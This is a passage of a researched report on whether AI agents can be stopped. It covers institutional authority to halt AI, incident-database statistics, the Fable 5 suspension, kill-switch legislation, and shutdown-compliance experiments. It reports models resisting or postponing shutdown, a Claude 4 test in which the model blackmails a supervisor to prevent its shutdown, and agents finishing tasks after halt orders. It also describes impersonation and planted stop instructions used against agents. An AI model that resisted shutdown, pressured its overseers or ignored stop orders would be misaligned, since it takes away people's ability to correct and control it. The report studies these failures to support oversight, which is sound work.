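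Automatic triggers also make mistakes. A rule that halts the agent after 20 deletions in ten seconds would have limited the loss in the example to about 20 messages, but it would also interrupt a legitimate clear-out of old newsletters. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want procedures for resuming safely after an unwarranted interruption. If resuming is slow or loses work, the people who run the agent will be tempted to raise the threshold until the trigger no longer fires when they need it.

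## The case that no single switch is enough

Whoever sets the threshold for an automatic halt decides how much harm an agent may do before it stops. Perez, a professor of law, argues that decisions like this are as much a part of stopping an agent as the switch is. On this view, a switch is useful only if somebody has the authority to use it, evidence that justifies using it, and a reason to act in time.

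### A button that nobody pressed

Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. About a dozen people walked past before one called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, Perez recounts. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) later reminded the public that anyone can stop an escalator by pressing the red button at its top or bottom. None of the passers-by did, although none of these accounts suggests that the button was broken. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

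In July the same escalator trapped another rider. This time the person just ahead pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station*, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. The MBTA had run a campaign about the buttons since the first accident. The campaign may have helped, but one rescue by somebody a few steps away isn't enough evidence to tell.

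People are also more likely to press a prominent escalator stop button needlessly, and an emergency stop can throw riders off their feet. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons for fear of pranksters. It put up signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

Trained people with clear instructions also fail to use stops. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. In a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they abandoned only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

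### Four questions about any stop

Perez divides the problem into four questions:

- What can people stop, at which point, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify stopping it?
- Whose knowledge counts when people make or contest that decision?

Only the first is about engineering. The answers change with the technology, and Perez compares four kinds of stop:

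| | What people can stop | Who may do it | Evidence needed | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once | Anyone present | A visible hazard | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Readings beyond limits fixed in advance | Certified experts' and officials' |
| Railway | A train, with effects on others nearby | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Signals defined in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
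| Agentic AI | Parts of the system, at several sites | Several firms, each for its own part | Largely the firm's own judgement | Divided among firms and users |

Shutting down a process plant takes skill, so the rules reserve it for qualified operators, but the person who notices the danger may be someone else. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Experts can also misread the evidence. In 2014, control-room staff at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, blamed alarms on a familiar fault. Toxic gas had caused the alarms, and it killed four workers.

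On a railway, a stopped train is a hazard to the one behind it, so the driver of the following train has to be warned. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to go at least three-quarters of a mile back along the line to clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

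Between stations, a passenger alarm on a modern British train alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. In 2013 a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but nobody told them it had worked. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

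Perez argues that these difficulties can all arise at once with agentic AI. Different firms control the six interruption sites, so each can halt its own part but none has authority over the whole. The agent may also resist a stop or corrupt the evidence people need to decide whether to order one. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system.

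Some agents are easier to govern. Yue's case was close to the escalator's, except that the stop command worked only if she typed the right word. The institutional argument applies mainly to agents that several organisations run together, or that affect people who have no control over them.

### What stopped harmful systems in practice

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often people stop harmful AI. The May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents, dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them separately for the other 1,400. For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight reports, then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether something could have.

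Perez settled the questions before the models started. The rules for resolving the models' disagreements were set later, after a preview of 200 incidents but before Perez applied them to the whole set. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came from:

- a company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product (76);
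- an order from a government agency or official (58);
- a court order (41);
- a platform or cloud provider cutting the system off (34);
- a technical cut-off inside the system (32).

Some stops were company decisions, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of it starting to produce racist messages. The technical cut-off, the closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, was the rarest kind of stop.

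Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, somebody had a usable way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible, but 506 cases lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology. An example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. People documented its errors and challenged it in court for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it. An example of missing technology is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla's cameras failed to distinguish a white lorry trailer from a bright sky.

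What was missing depended strongly on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Which element was missing also depended on how independently the system acted. Authority was missing in 87 per cent of these cases for systems that were not agents, 58 per cent for systems that assisted a person's decision, and 14 per cent for agents.

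The figure of 80 per cent shouldn't be taken as the rate at which people fail to stop AI, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a halt that prevents harm is unlikely to make the news. This probably also makes technical cut-offs look rarer than they are, since the best of them act before anyone is hurt. Perez also does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete. The 972 therefore include a case in which a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall, even though the mall docked its robots within days.

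The finding about missing authority is even less secure. Perez classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, although no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. Giving that fact more weight would move many of these cases to the other category, and moving 191 of the 506 would reverse the overall result.

Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models coding the incidents agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. There is no agreement figure for the division between authority and technology. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed the coding in five.

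The study offers very little evidence about software agents like Yue's. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents, and they account for 23 of the 30 agent cases in which technology was missing. Only six of the 30 involved software agents. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, and one of those was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer. The study supports the claim that institutions have stopped many harmful AI systems and could have stopped others, but it can't show how those institutions would cope with a software agent that does its damage in minutes.

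### An order that worked and a dispute about it

Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows that much can remain in dispute even when a halt works. Both products used the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks.

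The government's order came on 12 June, three days after the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the national-security concern in detail. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards, of which it had received only verbal evidence. The company complied, but argued that one narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

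The evidence included a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Even so, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before.

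Some US organisations regained access to Mythos after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in minimising the weakness. The government has not published its directive.

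Anthropic could stop the models by cutting off access, but it was less clear who had the authority to demand this. The government used export controls. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig regards this as an escalation in how the United States applies such controls to advanced AI. An executive order from earlier that month had set up voluntary checks on new models, but Perez finds no power in it to halt one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it used a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

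The two sides also disagreed about what the Amazon report proved and who should make the final judgment. There was no agreed standard for how serious a weakness must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a weakness on how much new capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily people can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it.

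A stop can be well designed even if it is used quickly and on incomplete evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. According to Perez, this differed from a badly designed stop because the agency had a statutory power to ground the aircraft and a procedure for returning it to service. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the changes each aircraft needed before flying again.

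A halt can also be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior stopped deep-water drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

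The Fable case is an imperfect model for stopping an agent, because the government was worried that people would misuse the product, not that it was acting on its own. Engineering also mattered more in this case than Perez's reading suggests. The order covered only foreign nationals, but it became a worldwide halt because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality.

### What the law requires

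Perez examined 40 instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping:

| Instrument | What it provides for |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A built-in way to interrupt high-risk systems; suspension by the organisation using one; withdrawal from the market |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Emergency shutdown at a government agency's request |
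| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister's order to end a breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Suspension or recall after a serious incident |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Removal of illegal content; suspension of services |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Limiting or stopping a service that poses a major security threat |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Loss of a licence when the licensee removes the system's ability to label its output |

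Only the EU Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide for halting a system in operation. The other laws act on a service or on someone's right to use it. No company policy in the survey commits a developer to including a way to halt a model that is already running. Perez also notes that the United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as some that make decisions about people's jobs or education. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), an organisation that uses such a system must suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk, and must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident,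 it must inform the provider first.

The Act does not define a safe state or specify what evidence justifies pressing the button. No public authority may press it, though authorities can use their powers over the market to have a system withdrawn or disabled. The duties are not yet in effect because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

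Article 60 of the older Korean act lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But under the act, the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt a shutdown function, so an agency could send a valid request to a company that has no way to carry it out. Korea's newer AI act funds research into how such a function might work.

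No U.S. federal AI law gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The bill that comes closest is the House's *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

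The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that one of the following had happened:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
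- loss of control, meaning that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would get neither a universal switch nor direct access to developers' servers. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then check. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but that request would not suspend the order. It could also go to court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

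This would settle much of what was disputed in June. It names who may give the order, lists the incidents that justify one, and provides for an appeal. On its face, the Amazon report would not have qualified, because it described a weakness that people could exploit and none of the four events. But the bill has gaps of its own:

- The emergency power begins only after an incident, so it does not cover a danger that officials can see coming.
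- Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too slow for an agent that does its damage in minutes.
- Read literally, "a goal that is not a goal intended" by the developer or operator could cover trivial misbehaviour, leaving the proportionality rule to prevent overreaction.
- The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service, as Perez points out.

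The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. The intrusion began in an internal test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers, but the bill does not settle the point.

The Kill Switch Act was in a House subcommittee when Perez wrote in early October. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

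In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced another bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), it seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. The bill is closer to the problem most organisations face, because it concerns the networks where agents work as well as the companies that make the models. The same deadline applies to it.

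### The reply from engineering

One objection is that the authority to order a stop is useless if nothing can carry out the order. Korea's shutdown provision has this weakness, and Perez's own figures support the objection. Among cases where a stop was possible but absent, technology was missing in 80 per cent of the physical cases and 86 per cent of the agent cases. The agent cases are more relevant here, although most involved vehicles and robots.

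Courts and agencies are also slow, and Perez accepts that they are worst equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. Hugging Face's own defences stopped OpenAI's agents without an order from anyone.

The engineers also cite the history of the railways. As trains became faster, guards could no longer walk back far enough to warn the next one. Railways gave crews a wire to clip across both rails, which made the signalling system treat the track as occupied and automatically turn the signals to danger. Aviation has similarly introduced automated warnings that are hard to ignore for pilots who continue unstable approaches. In both cases, engineers improved the stop by leaving less for people to do or decide.

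But the law can also create the missing technology. In 1893, Congress required railways to fit trains with brakes that the driver could control from the engine. Perez proposes a similar duty for AI, under which whoever controls an interruption site would have to maintain a working way to halt the agent there. Before deploying an agent, the firms that run it together would have to agree on a plan for stopping it.

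Perez doubts that voluntary cooperation would be enough. The Conficker worm began spreading between computers in November 2008, and security companies and internet registries later formed a coalition to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Perez would let a public agency order computing providers and other infrastructure firms to interrupt a particular agent's activity in an emergency. Each order would have to give reasons, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still necessary. This would fill some gaps in the Kill Switch Act. It would also give the agency considerable power over firms that may not know what their customers' agents are doing, so the proposal's value would depend on how precisely those firms could identify the targeted agent.

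Other proposals would help when nobody gives a stop order in time. Equipment under an agent's control would have a manual stop that anyone nearby could use without a password. Certain actions, such as large payments or deletions, would take effect only after a delay, giving people time to intervene. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, so that people would have less reason to hesitate before halting an agent.

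Perez also wants agents to obey only authenticated stop commands. This is compatible with a button that anyone can press, because the two suit different hazards. An open button makes sense when the danger is visible and a mistaken stop does little harm, as with an oven. When a mistaken stop would do more harm, or when the command can come from anywhere on the internet, it is worth checking who sent it.

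The two sides therefore disagree mainly about where the effort should go, and less about what to build. When an agent does its damage in seconds, institutions can help only beforehand, by requiring a switch and deciding who or what may trigger it. Questions of authority and evidence matter more when the decision takes hours or days, as in the Fable case. Yue already had all the authority she needed, so a law could have helped her only by requiring a stop that worked reliably from her phone.

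## Do agents stop when they are told to?

Yue's orders probably didn't reach the model in time, so her case is weak evidence about whether a model will obey a stop order it receives. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by interrupting models in the middle of tasks and recording what they do next.

A model can fail such a test without resisting shutdown, that is, without acting to prevent or delay it. It may miss the order among pages of other text, or notice the order but finish the job first. The theorems about shutdown concern resistance, but published failure rates often combine all three kinds of failure.

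### Shutdown in the middle of a maths task

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad calls it the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

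Those figures come from prompts that didn't include a request to allow the shutdown, so they don't measure disobedience. With that request added, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt included an explanation that the request applied even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2 per cent only with an instruction that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

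A model might behave like this to preserve itself, or because it treats the maths problems as more important than the warning. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a brief investigation from 2025, favours the second explanation. The company's interpretability team read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced during the task and found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the prompt stated that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

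According to Thorstad, the team got the same result with three leading models by telling them to comply by continuing to request the next task. Resistance also disappeared when the prompt explained that a more capable system would replace the model, which would be wiped. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning that. The result doesn't rule out a weak preference for continuing to run, which clear instructions can outweigh, but it makes self-preservation a poor explanation of the original figures.

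Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw conclusions about catastrophes from the Palisade experiment. Carrying on with maths problems harms nobody, so the models had no reason to think that stopping mattered. The experiment was one study of one task. Most of the failures to stop came from a single model, Grok 4, which people already considered unusually risky. Clearer instructions also made the behaviour go away.

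These are fair objections to an argument about human extinction. But the resistance can be blamed on Grok 4 only in the versions of the test that asked for compliance. Without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten. And an owner trying to save an inbox needs to know only whether the agent will stop, not whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers act to prevent it, which is enough to make a request to stop unreliable.

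### A halt message during routine work

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested direct orders rather than warnings of a coming shutdown. It used a standard notice that a server can send to any agent working on it. Compliance is voluntary, as with the robots.txt file that a website uses to ask crawlers to keep away. One version of the notice asks an agent not to start. Another, the halt, tells a running agent to issue no more commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator. Under the standard, the agent must stop even if its task is unfinished.

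In the main halt experiment, an agent had to check a server's health and write a summary. It chose its own commands to look up disk space, memory, load and the busiest processes. After the first or second command, the test software delivered the halt either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. Other runs had no halt, to confirm that the agents would otherwise finish. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

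| | Stopped at once | Mentioned the halt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Halt in the command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Halt in the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| No halt | 0 of 20 (all finished the task) | 0 of 20 |

After being told to halt, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. When the halt message was in the conversation, they tended to complete the check, write the summary and only then mention that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology. The position of the message strongly affected whether the agents acknowledged it but had no effect on whether they obeyed it.

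The runs without a halt also revealed a scoring error. An early rule counted the word "recuse" as a sign that the agent had noticed the halt, but the test account was called "recuse-demo", so the word also appeared in ordinary process lists. The rule counted one agent as having noticed a halt when none was sent, and Munirathinam replaced it.

It would be harsh to call these agents defiant, since the commands they ran after the stop order were harmless and read-only, and the task was nearly over. Munirathinam concedes that the score doesn't distinguish an agent that is wrapping up from one that disregards the order. But if an agent finishes deleting a mailbox before acknowledging an order to stop, it has failed its owner in either case.

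Not all models behave like this. With the same server and the halt again in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs and mentioned the halt in 19. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini finished the job in all ten runs that had no halt, so it wasn't just quitting early regardless.

Gemini isn't more compliant in general, though. When the notice asked agents not to start work on the server, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini in only 11. Munirathinam concludes that requests work less well in the middle of a task than at the start. Gemini complied more often in the middle, but samples of 20 are too small to say whether that difference is real. At the least, a model's compliance at the start doesn't predict whether it will stop halfway.

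Milder notices had even less effect. A notice asking agents to slow down did not measurably change how many commands they ran, so it looks like a poor substitute for a speed limit in the software. When a notice asked only for acknowledgement, no agent gave one in any of 100 runs, though in 12 of those the model, Meta's Llama 3.3, never registered the notice.

Munirathinam attributes the failure to halt to the same pressure to finish that Schlatter and colleagues found, and gives that study's highest resistance rate as 97 per cent, even with an instruction to allow shutdown. Thorstad's account probably leaves out the condition that produced this rate, since all its figures are lower.

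### A halt built into the loop

Munirathinam then compared asking agents to stop with enforcing the stop, using six models and a simulated task. Agents that were free to decide stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. Across all 120 runs, agents took a total of 195 actions after the halt arrived.

To enforce the stop, Munirathinam added an interceptor to the harness. It scanned each tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one. The interceptor stopped all 120 runs and never fired in 60 runs that contained no halt.

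The score of 120 out of 120 comes from the interceptor, which ends the loop once the notice appears in a tool result, before the model produces any more output. Any model would have had the same score, so it doesn't measure how the models behave. Munirathinam calls the result true "by construction" and treats it as an engineering check. It shows that the interceptor worked with six real models, some of which requested several tools at once.

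Munirathinam expressly limits the guarantee to agents that run inside the wrapped loop and whose tool results pass through the interceptor. The contrast between 23 and 100 per cent therefore shows what owners gain by wrapping a loop they control, but not what share of all agents such a halt would stop.

### Newer models and signed orders

Most of the models in those experiments are now out of date. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which Thornley co-authored, tests seven more recent ones, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

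Their method can turn any recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test. They cut the recording at some point, add a request to stop, and ask a model to respond as if it had been doing the work. They used 50 recordings from each of three sources: a software bug-fixing benchmark, a command-line benchmark, and real sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. With six wordings of the request and ten cutting points per recording, they had 63,000 tests across the seven models.

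The requests carried a digital signature, which the model could ask the test software to check before deciding whether to stop, postpone or refuse. In a smaller set of runs on the two benchmarks, the request was plain text with no signature or named operator. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model postponed, refused or went on working.

| Model | Bug fixes, signed | Command line, signed | Developer sessions, signed | Command line, plain text |
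|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 |

This is far better than GPT-4o's results, and the best models almost always complied with a signed request. But people in a hurry send plain-text requests, and Fable 5 failed to comply with nearly a quarter of those on command-line jobs. In 77 per cent of the plain-text failures across both benchmarks, the model went on with the task without refusing or asking for more time.

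The signature may not explain all of the improvement. In the command-line tests, GPT-5.6-Sol checked it only 7 per cent of the time, yet its failure rate fell from 3.7 to 0.3 per cent. The signed version also named a trusted operator and listed the available responses, and these clearer instructions probably helped.

The percentages make the models look slightly better than they are, because they exclude empty or garbled replies that neither stopped nor continued the task. On command-line jobs with signed requests, such replies made up 6 per cent of Fable 5's responses and 20 per cent of DeepSeek's. An agent that gives such a reply isn't deleting anything at that moment, but its run hasn't ended, and the harness may call the model again.

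Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons the agents gave for not stopping. In 39 per cent of the failures on command-line jobs, the agent treated the request as suspicious. Most of these cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check that could have shown whether the request was genuine. In another 22 per cent of the command-line failures, the agent put the task first. On bug fixes, the agent gave no reason in over half of the failures.

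Some of the agents' explanations clearly give unfinished work as a reason to continue. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its budget, it tried to finish faster: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another test, Kimi confirmed the signature on a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. On bug fixes, failures rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of a recording to 1.2 per cent in the last. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour, but this rise supports the explanations given here.

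Doubt about the sender can't explain all the failures, because 61 per cent of those in the developer sessions came after the software had confirmed that the signature was genuine. In about 18 per cent of the failures in these sessions, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing, which is closer to choosing the wrong command by mistake.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a major limitation of the test. It begins when the order arrives, so an agent that talked its operator out of ordering a shutdown would score as fully compliant. The models also had no switch to tamper with, and the software blocked any commands they issued. The results can therefore show that a model ignored or declined an order, but not that it would have actively resisted one. All the tasks involved software, and developers have already replaced some of the seven models.

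Because models may behave differently when they suspect a test, the researchers asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was at least 0.95 for the two benchmarks once the stop request was added. For the developer sessions it was 0.79, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts of real use. The developer sessions are therefore the most trustworthy part of the study, and four of the seven models had no failures in them.

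### Stopping for the wrong person

An agent that stops for anyone can get a perfect compliance score. Biyani and colleagues hid emergency halt instructions in files and database results that the agents read during their work, where no genuine operator would put them. Each model encountered 32 of these instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26, Grok 4.6 for 15 and GPT-5.6-Sol for 12. Kimi and DeepSeek each stopped for 5, Fable 5 for 1 and Qwen for none.

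Fable 5 and Qwen were also among the models that most often ignored plain requests. Their developers may have trained them to distrust orders in the material they read, because attackers plant such orders to take control of agents, which is called prompt injection. A model that resists prompt injection well may also ignore a genuine stop request that arrives in the same way. Of these seven models, only DeepSeek complied with more than 90 per cent of the plain requests on command-line jobs while also stopping for fewer than 20 per cent of the planted ones.

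Perez's account of a shutdown by an impostor comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave on a private server. The agents ran on OpenClaw and took instructions through the chat service Discord. After failing to get private information from an agent called Ash, one researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. Ash wasn't fooled, because each Discord user has an ID number that stays the same when the display name changes.

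The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicions and accepted the impostor as Chris. It then deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and personality. According to the case summary, Ash also complied with an order to shut down the system, though the screenshot caption mentions only that it began preparing to.

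Ash refused when another researcher, who was not posing as its owner, pressed it to delete its main memory file. Whether it complied depended on who it thought was speaking, and a display name was enough to convince it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but this works only on services that have such IDs.

Agents can also send false stop orders. Another researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared "constitution" that the researcher could still edit, then added a "security test day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash e-mailed another agent to try to get it to shut down. When several agents share a channel, a stop order may come from an agent that someone else is manipulating.

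An agent's decision is harder still when claims of authority conflict. In a small trial by Munirathinam, a server's notice barred automated access, but the agent had been told in its instructions that the owner had authorised it. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, which was arguably correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, withdrew in both of its runs, treating the server's notice as the better authority. Both policies are defensible, so the person deploying an agent should choose between them in advance.

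An enforced stop can also be forged. Munirathinam's interceptor ends the loop whenever it finds the right words in a tool result, and the standard as described has no signature to check. Anyone who can put those words into a file that the agent reads could stop the agent, and more reliably than by fooling the model. A signed halt would prevent this, but the owner would have to protect the signing key from theft and still be able to use it in an emergency.

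### What better training and clearer requests can fix

An agent's failure to notice a stop order is the easiest failure to fix, and the fix hardly requires a better model. Munirathinam recommends sending the order through whichever channel the agent treats as instructions, rather than in command output. Models can use messages that arrive there during a task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during website tasks to add to the request, correct it or withdraw part of it. After a correction, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half of the tasks within about 15 further actions, while runs that never received the correction almost always failed. The study didn't test orders to stop altogether, so it shows only that messages sent during a task get through.

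An agent that finishes its job before stopping is putting the job ahead of the stop, and both training and wording can change that priority. Grok 4's resistance fell from 72 to 2 per cent when the instruction became emphatic enough. An owner can't count on writing such an instruction during an emergency, but can include it in the agent's standing instructions beforehand.

General warnings also help somewhat. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated jobs in which a user pressed them to act unsafely. One of its five failure categories covers bad responses to monitoring, interruption or correction. Reminding the agents of their limits reduced unsafe behaviour in most categories.

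But changing an agent's priorities can also make it stop when it should continue. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop on their own judgement when an earlier stage of an analysis has failed and carrying on would be pointless. When the instructions said clearly that a justified stop counted as completing the job, GPT-6-astra stopped correctly in 79 per cent of such cases, up from 23 per cent. However, the share of cases in which it correctly continued fell from 82 to 67 per cent. Twelve of the 13 agents still stopped correctly less than half the time. Obeying an order is simpler than judging when to stop, but the result suggests that developers who train a model to stop more readily should also check how often it stops unnecessarily.

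Resistance is the least understood of these failures. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional e-mails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the system down. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Unlike the agents that finished a disk check after a halt, this one acted against the person who could stop it.

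Such behaviour seems rare when the scenario isn't built to provoke it. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran 21 agents through realistic workplace scenarios in which no one asked for anything harmful. Another model judged whether the agents took risky actions, such as deceiving people or disclosing private data. Agents resorted to blackmail in 0.3 per cent of the scenarios designed to test for it. When scenarios gave them a motive to resist shutdown or restrictions, they took the risky action 15.8 per cent of the time. The average across all motives was 20.9 per cent, and the rate was 26 per cent when the temptation was to save effort.

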